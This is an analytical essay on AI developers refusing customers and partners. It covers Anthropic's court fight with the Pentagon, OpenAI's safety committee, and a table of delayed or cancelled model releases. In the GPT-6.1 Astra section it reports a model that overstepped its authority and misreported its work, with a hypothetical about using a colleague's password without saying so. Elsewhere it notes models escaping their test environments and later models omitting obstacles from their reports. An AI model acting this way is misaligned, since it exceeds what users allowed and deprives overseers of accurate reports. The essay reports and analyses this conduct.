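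The two courts differed on these facts. Lin described one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and noted that the agency had been using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. On the military operation, she found that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor a question, that the company had done nothing to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection. These incidents can reasonably make a customer want clearer terms, but they are weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat.

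On speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because the company wanted more regulation of AI. On procedure, it found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. According to Anthropic's petition, however, the majority excused missing steps as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin had refused to make that assumption about the other designation.

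The majority also deferred to the government on the larger question, writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. That would be a serious danger, and a court has little ability to estimate it.

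The weakness of the majority's reading is its breadth. A truck maker that fits a speed limiter arranges how its truck operates, so it could fall within the definition if the army wanted to drive faster. The statute also requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But these requirements will give a supplier little protection if judges defer to him on both findings.

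Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether the statute covered Anthropic. (According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but that was the majority's view, so the summary is almost certainly missing a "not".) In its petition, Anthropic relies on her dissent and argues that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

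This seems the better reading of the list. A drafter who writes "sabotage", then "maliciously", and ends with "otherwise manipulate" is more likely to be describing tampering than ordinary product design. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "adversary" in the earlier law but "any person" in 2018, so it presumably meant the later law to be broader.

Anthropic filed its petition on 13 October, asking either the same three judges or the full court to reconsider. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases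 since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing might not change the result.

### What a supplier can still refuse

A court could protect a developer in Anthropic's position by upholding its right not to sell, shielding it from punishment beyond the lost contract, or requiring the customer to keep doing business with it.

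**The right not to sell** survived both rulings, though neither court had to test it properly. No judge ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without the two bans, and Hegseth chose to exclude the company rather than use the Defense Production Act against it. Even some of the Pentagon's supporters accept the right. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, wrote that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). He objected to a vendor that stays in the supply chain while keeping control over lawful military uses. It is unclear from these rulings who would win if the government did invoke the act against a developer.

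Anthropic kept much of its freedom from further punishment, but not all of it. Lin's ruling stops federal agencies from carrying out Trump's ban and removes Hegseth's boycott. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for the department, but the rest of the government can still buy it. A bootmaker that supplies the Pentagon can therefore use Claude for its emails, but a company designing a missile for the Pentagon can't use it on that project, so Anthropic loses business from customers who never objected to its terms.

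Part of the protection Lin gave Anthropic also depends on the company having spoken in public, since freedom of speech applied because officials punished it for its statements. A safety committee that refused a use privately and never explained itself would have a weaker free speech claim, though it could still argue that the government had denied it a fair hearing or misused a statute. Committees that value confidentiality might want to consider this before a dispute begins.

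Neither ruling gives a developer the right to keep its customer. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her March order did not require it to use Anthropic's products. Anthropic had not asked for such a requirement and had offered to help the department move to another vendor.

Under the D.C. Circuit majority's definition, building a limit into the model makes the developer a supply-chain risk. A developer selling to the Pentagon might therefore be legally safer putting the limit in a contract, which is normally the weaker form of restriction. However, Anthropic's main restriction on Claude Gov was already a contract term, and it did not protect the company.

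### What the refusal cost

The $200 million agreement ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year. That is roughly 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The share was larger when Anthropic signed, because its revenue was much smaller then. Even so, Anthropic could easily have afforded to lose the Pentagon as a direct customer.

The boycott threatened far more revenue than the loss of the agreement did. Anthropic told the court that if the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department. It estimated the loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least 20 times the yearly value of the agreement. The Pentagon was a dominant partner because a boycott could seriously damage Anthropic, even though losing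 the Pentagon's own business could not.

The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began ending their use of Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were afraid or unsure about doing business with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships across the industry.

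Lin's first order came 27 days after the president's post and stopped most of this. The government later argued that Anthropic had suffered no real harm, citing reports from April and June 2026 that its revenue was growing. Lin gave the reports little weight because her order was in force by then. That is legally right, but it also means the record cannot show how badly the full boycott would have hurt the company.

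Anthropic has said that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters. The figure in Lin's order is a forecast of what Anthropic would lose without her protection, not a count of sales already lost. It came from Anthropic's own staff, who had an incentive to make it large, though the government offered nothing to rebut it. Accounts also differ on whether the original agreement ended. The Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

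Whatever the loss was, it did not stop Anthropic from growing or from selling shares to the public at a record valuation that autumn. In the earlier inequality, q was close to one, since Hegseth had announced the penalty in advance and clearly meant it, and L was very large. Anthropic refused anyway, then greatly reduced L by going to court. This is good evidence that a rich developer can refuse a powerful customer and survive.

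The result might differ for other developers and partners. A small company that earned most of its revenue from defence contractors might have failed within those 27 days, or given in before they began. A cloud company cannot give orders to other customers, but it could withhold chips. If it chose not to renew a contract, Anthropic could not ask a judge to rule that decision unconstitutional.

The punishment may also have deterred people outside Anthropic. In a brief to Lin, 38 people who work in AI warned that it would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. The trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. A committee at another company could now decide not to object because of what happened to Anthropic.

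### Who supplied the military instead

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The exact terms matter, but the litigation provides a poor public record of them. According to Lin's order, an article published in March quoted an internal memo in which Amodei described a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had allegedly agreed on as "safety theater" and accused them of lying about these issues. Amodei was writing about a rival on the day he lost a customer to it, so his description of the contract is not neutral.

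Hegseth's January memorandum required an "any lawful use" clause in any Defense Department contract for AI services, so a supplier that signed afterwards presumably accepted one unless it obtained an exception. Hegseth had also told Anthropic that his other vendors did not raise its concerns. Google and the other companies with department agreements may have negotiated limits of their own, but if they did, Hegseth could evidently accept them.

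If OpenAI runs the model itself, a safety layer could block a forbidden request without relying on the department's honesty, which Anthropic's contract term could not do. OpenAI may see as little as Anthropic did if the department runs the model. But on the D.C. Circuit's reading, a safeguard that stops a lawful military task would also count as manipulation. The statute would then protect OpenAI no more than it protected Anthropic, and OpenAI would depend on the department's willingness to tolerate the safeguard.

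There is still no public evidence that OpenAI's SSC reviewed the agreement. The speed of the announcement does not rule out a review, because the two sides could have been negotiating for some time and the committee could have seen a draft. But if its members first saw the terms that week, they would have had trouble examining a military contract thoroughly.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's rivals, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Fifteen briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. The employees could oppose the designation without opposing their employers' contracts, and there is no sign that their brief changed any company's terms.

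The refusal probably changed who supplied the military more than what the military could do. Anthropic could, at least formally, bar Claude from autonomous weapons, but it could not bar another company's model. Amodei's offer to help with the transition made the switch easier. If the available models were about equally good, the department lost little beyond the time and effort of replacing Claude.

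There are two reasons to think it lost somewhat more than that. First, Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and threatened to force Anthropic to supply it, which he would have had less reason to do if any other model would serve as well. Second, the government returned to Anthropic for its next model, Mythos, which the company was providing for cyber defence. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, and White House officials discussed working with the company. News reports indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy the model. The government evidently found it hard to do without Anthropic altogether, which gave the company some bargaining power that a supplier of ordinary software would not have had.

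None of this shows that the military has used a rival's model for mass surveillance or to let a machine decide to kill. It may have wanted the freedom to do so later, or objected on principle to a supplier's veto. Either way, the refusal kept Anthropic from taking part, but only an act of Congress or the same refusal by every capable supplier could have constrained the department.

### Who at Anthropic refused

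Throughout the record, Amodei is the person who refused. He negotiated with Michael, met Hegseth and announced the decision in Anthropic's name. Heck was with him at the crucial meeting. Lin's order mentions no decision by the board, its safety and risk committee or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They may well have discussed the dispute, since it threatened billions of dollars in revenue, but the record does not show that any of them took part in the refusal.

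The case is therefore evidence about a chief executive rather than a safety body. The founders' voting power left Amodei in little danger of losing his job over the Pentagon's business. He also controlled the staff, lawyers and public statements the company needed once the government retaliated. A committee that refused against its chief executive's wishes would have none of these. It would need the company to pay for the lawsuit and defend the decision in public, and a chief executive who wanted the contract could settle with the customer instead.

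## Which releases have been delayed or cancelled, and against whose wishes

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that by May 2026 the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony from the transcript. Kolter said the committee had also caused many other delays less formally, by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

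Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that OpenAI's committee uses its powers. But outsiders do not know which models were involved, or when and why the committee wanted more time. A delay could mean a week's wait for a minor update or two months' wait for a flagship model. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, before the pauses and the cancellation that summer and autumn.

Kolter's remark about pushback is decent evidence about OpenAI's management but weak evidence about Microsoft. He would probably know if OpenAI's managers had resisted. He is less likely to know about a partner's objections, because an unhappy investor or cloud company would presumably complain to Sam Altman rather than to a professor who chairs a board committee.

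The requests for data may matter more in practice than the two formal ones. A manager can argue with a refusal, but withholding test results makes him look as if he is hiding something. The company's staff also have to produce the data, so even a committee without staff of its own can slow a launch by asking a good question.

### The delays on record

| Product or activity | Who decided | Reason given | Length | Cost and substitute | Known objection |
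|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed OpenAI models, before May 2026 | The SSC asked for the delays | Not public | Not public | Not public | None, according to Kolter |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | OpenAI | More safety tests | Open-ended when announced | Not public | None known |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | The model's skill at finding security holes | About two months, until a similar model with more safeguards | Selected organisations could use it | None known |
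| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | OpenAI | Security, and the next model's hacking ability | Two weeks for one kind of training | Slower work on later models | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra, released 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | More safety tests | Not stated | Some businesses got it first, most paying customers soon after | None known |
| OpenAI's training and testing, September 2026 | OpenAI | A model in training had reached the internet | 11 days, though some work may have stopped for longer | Slower work on later models | None known |
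| GPT-6.1 Astra, due October 2026 | OpenAI | Overstepping its authority and misreporting its work | 50 days from the announcement to the next Astra model | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Some users threatened to switch to Anthropic |
| A Muse model from Meta, 2026 | Meta | Safety and security | Not known | Not known | None known |

Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, and the developer cannot recall them once people have copied them, which makes the case for more tests unusually strong. Altman announced the open-weight model's delay himself, and it was the second for that model, according to Somatirtha in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*. This could be one of the two delays that Kolter's committee requested, but nobody has said so.

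Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers during tests, The Conway Daily Sun reports. Through Project Glasswing, the company let selected organisations use the model to defend their own systems, and on 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for broader use, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

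A restricted release is probably the easiest kind of refusal to justify to a partner, because the developer can include that partner among the first users. Cloud companies also have an interest in learning about the holes in their own software before criminals do, so it is unsurprising that neither Google nor Amazon is known to have complained. In a more striking reaction, the Trump administration was considering by early May a process for government review of powerful models before release, according to a New York Times report that the Conway Daily Sun cites.

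OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after concluding that the model's hacking ability might be critical, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Altman said the company had needed "some extra time" to meet its standards, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. OpenAI then released the model to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's handling of Mythos. OpenAI may have found it easier to delay because its main rival had already made customers wait.

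OpenAI paused training twice, both times after its models got past the limits of their test or training environments. In August it stopped some training and testing, including, for two weeks, one kind of training that prepares models for release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

The September pause went further, covering training, evaluation and the use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI would end the pause only once its testing environments were secure enough to contain the models and it was monitoring them live. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which would mean it ended in early October. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), published on 17 November, says that training had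 "only recently resumed". Perhaps OpenAI restarted different systems at different times.

Partners have less reason to fight a training pause than a cancelled launch. They can keep selling existing models, and the loss comes months later, when a product with no promised release date arrives late. The pauses show that OpenAI's managers can halt work that the SSC may have no written power to stop.

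Meta's case is even weaker evidence about partners. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry did not need a collective slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The example suited his argument that companies can be trusted to slow down by themselves. He also controls a majority of Meta's votes, so no investor could have overruled him.

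### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Journal's report, calls the cancellation a rare case of a large developer abandoning a release over safety.

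The new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, which measure how far a model does what people want. Jain said the model was not always honest about what it had or had not done. Jain also said it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this could be unsafe.

These faults came with an improvement that customers wanted. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, which tended to give up when a task became difficult, a habit Jain called laziness. For example, if a model were asked to repair a broken sales report but lacked the password to the sales database, a lazy model would stop, while a persistent one might find a colleague's password in an old file and repair the report without mentioning how. OpenAI had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour, and Jain said Astra "didn't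 quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI had commercial reasons both to release the model and to cancel it. A company that pays for an AI agent does not want one that misreports its own work, and Microsoft might have been reluctant to sell such an agent. If so, the cancellation was partly ordinary quality control. A safety body would find it harder to sustain a refusal if the model served its buyers well and endangered only other people.

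Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, gave British MPs a slightly different explanation. He said the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered the decision as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously. That is reasonable, since the company gave up a flagship launch the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models.

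Some people will suspect that OpenAI wanted publicity. It attracted enormous attention in 2019 by withholding its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, and two students matched the model's performance a few months later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Jackson expected the same accusation over GPT-6.1 Astra, but pointed out that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. OpenAI's stated reason, that the model misled users, is also poor advertising, whereas calling a model too powerful is at least a boast.

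It is unclear whether the SSC took part in the decision. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns, and Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" because no outside authority had required it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published seven weeks later, says that the company's safety decisions "may be" reviewed with an internal advisory group and overseen by the SSC. None of these accounts says that the committee was involved in this decision. Managers may have dropped the model before it reached the committee's final review, perhaps because they expected the committee to reject it. If so, the committee would have influenced the decision without voting on it.

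The timing made a refusal easier than usual. On the same day, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to restrict OpenAI's development of models, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI was also apologising to Australia for an intrusion by its agents. Launching a model known to exceed its authority would have been very hard to defend that autumn. In the inequality used earlier, the chance of a penalty (d) and its size (P) were both unusually high, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny.

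The cancellation had a limited effect on customers because OpenAI had other recent models. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI upgraded Sol to GPT-6.1 at its conference on 29 September, according to Webtekno's Turkish article *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

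Sol is the cheaper model for everyday coding and writing. Webtekno reports that in the next generation, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra, at about a fifth of the cost, on a test of whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. If the 6.1 models were similarly close, many programmers would hardly have missed the cancelled model. But that model's main attraction was finishing long, demanding tasks without help, and Sol was probably a weaker substitute there. It is also unclear whether GPT-6.1 Sol had to pass the same tests as the cancelled model.

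OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Its predecessor had been due in October, so customers who wanted an improved Astra waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned. Jackson reports that OpenAI intended to build later versions on the same base model, so the cancellation was much more like a delay.

According to the new model's safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That sounds close to one of the two faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, or the two tests may have measured different things. OpenAI does not seem to have published the cancelled model's scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved or the standard for release fell.

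There were commercial reasons to release it then. Bloomberg reports that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. There is no evidence that investors affected the decision, but a partner would find it much easier to get an unpublished condition relaxed than to overturn a public refusal.

### Launches that went ahead

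Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT in 2022 without any real communication with the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness. If she is right, the directors had no chance to refuse the release.

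In May 2024 OpenAI's leaders set a launch date for GPT-4o that left about a week to test for catastrophic risk. According to The Decoder's summary of a Washington Post report, safety staff felt pressure to finish on time, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. A company spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said they had completed all the tests, but that the compressed schedule was "just not the best way to do it".

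That episode happened before the SSC became independent and before Kolter arrived, so it does not contradict his testimony. It shows how a launch date can make a safety process ineffective without anyone overruling it. No partner is known to have demanded the date, and OpenAI did hold back the same model's voice feature for further safety tests.

The SSC also depends on employees willing to bring it bad news. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had written to its board and safety committees, asking the company to suspend work on models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI denied that their warnings had anything to do with the dismissals and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. Even if the denial is true, other employees might hesitate to write a similar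 letter.

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The title suggests that Anthropic did not want to slow down while others continued, presumably because it thought a developer that stops alone would lose ground to its rivals without making the world much safer.

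That is a serious argument, but the new pledge makes a refusal harder to defend when the race is closest and partners are most impatient. Anthropic's directors could have told an investor under the old pledge that company policy left them no choice, whereas the investor can now answer that a rival has caught up.

The new policy took effect on the day of Pete Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, but the policy and the Pentagon dispute concerned different matters, and no public evidence shows that the dispute caused the change. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview less than two months after dropping the pledge, so a developer can evidently hold a model back without such a pledge.

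### What an unopposed delay can prove

A delay that nobody opposed is little evidence of whether a safety body could withstand opposition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong committee's refusal stands 90% of the time when a partner fights it, a weak committee's stands 20% of the time, and either committee's always stands when nobody objects. An observer who starts out thinking OpenAI's committee is equally likely to be strong or weak should still think so after ten unopposed delays. A single refusal that stood against a determined partner would raise the probability that the committee is strong to about 82%.

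A defender of the SSC could reply that the lack of opposition is evidence of a strong committee, since partners rarely fight when they expect to lose. If partners objected to 30% of a weak committee's refusals but only 5% of a strong one's, three unopposed delays would raise the probability that the committee is strong from 50% to about 71%.

However, a weak committee can also avoid objections by delaying only models that no important partner is waiting for, so the three delays again prove nothing. Distinguishing a weak committee from a strong one would require knowing which launches it approved despite doubts, and those approvals are even less public than the refusals.

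The length of the delays matters too. A company can bear seven weeks without a new flagship model if its previous one is still among the best. A September 2026 estimate by Mozilla put the leading closed American models a little over four months ahead of their open-weight competitors, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. After a six-month refusal, a partner could therefore have a free substitute and very little reason to buy from the developer.

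Kolter's testimony, OpenAI's statements and the press reports on these releases do not describe any case in which a safety body stopped a launch that its main partner had demanded. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon met fierce opposition, but the company's chief executive made that decision, and it concerned how a customer could use a model already in service. Microsoft's test in India did put a partner in conflict with a safety panel's procedure, and Microsoft went ahead with the test.
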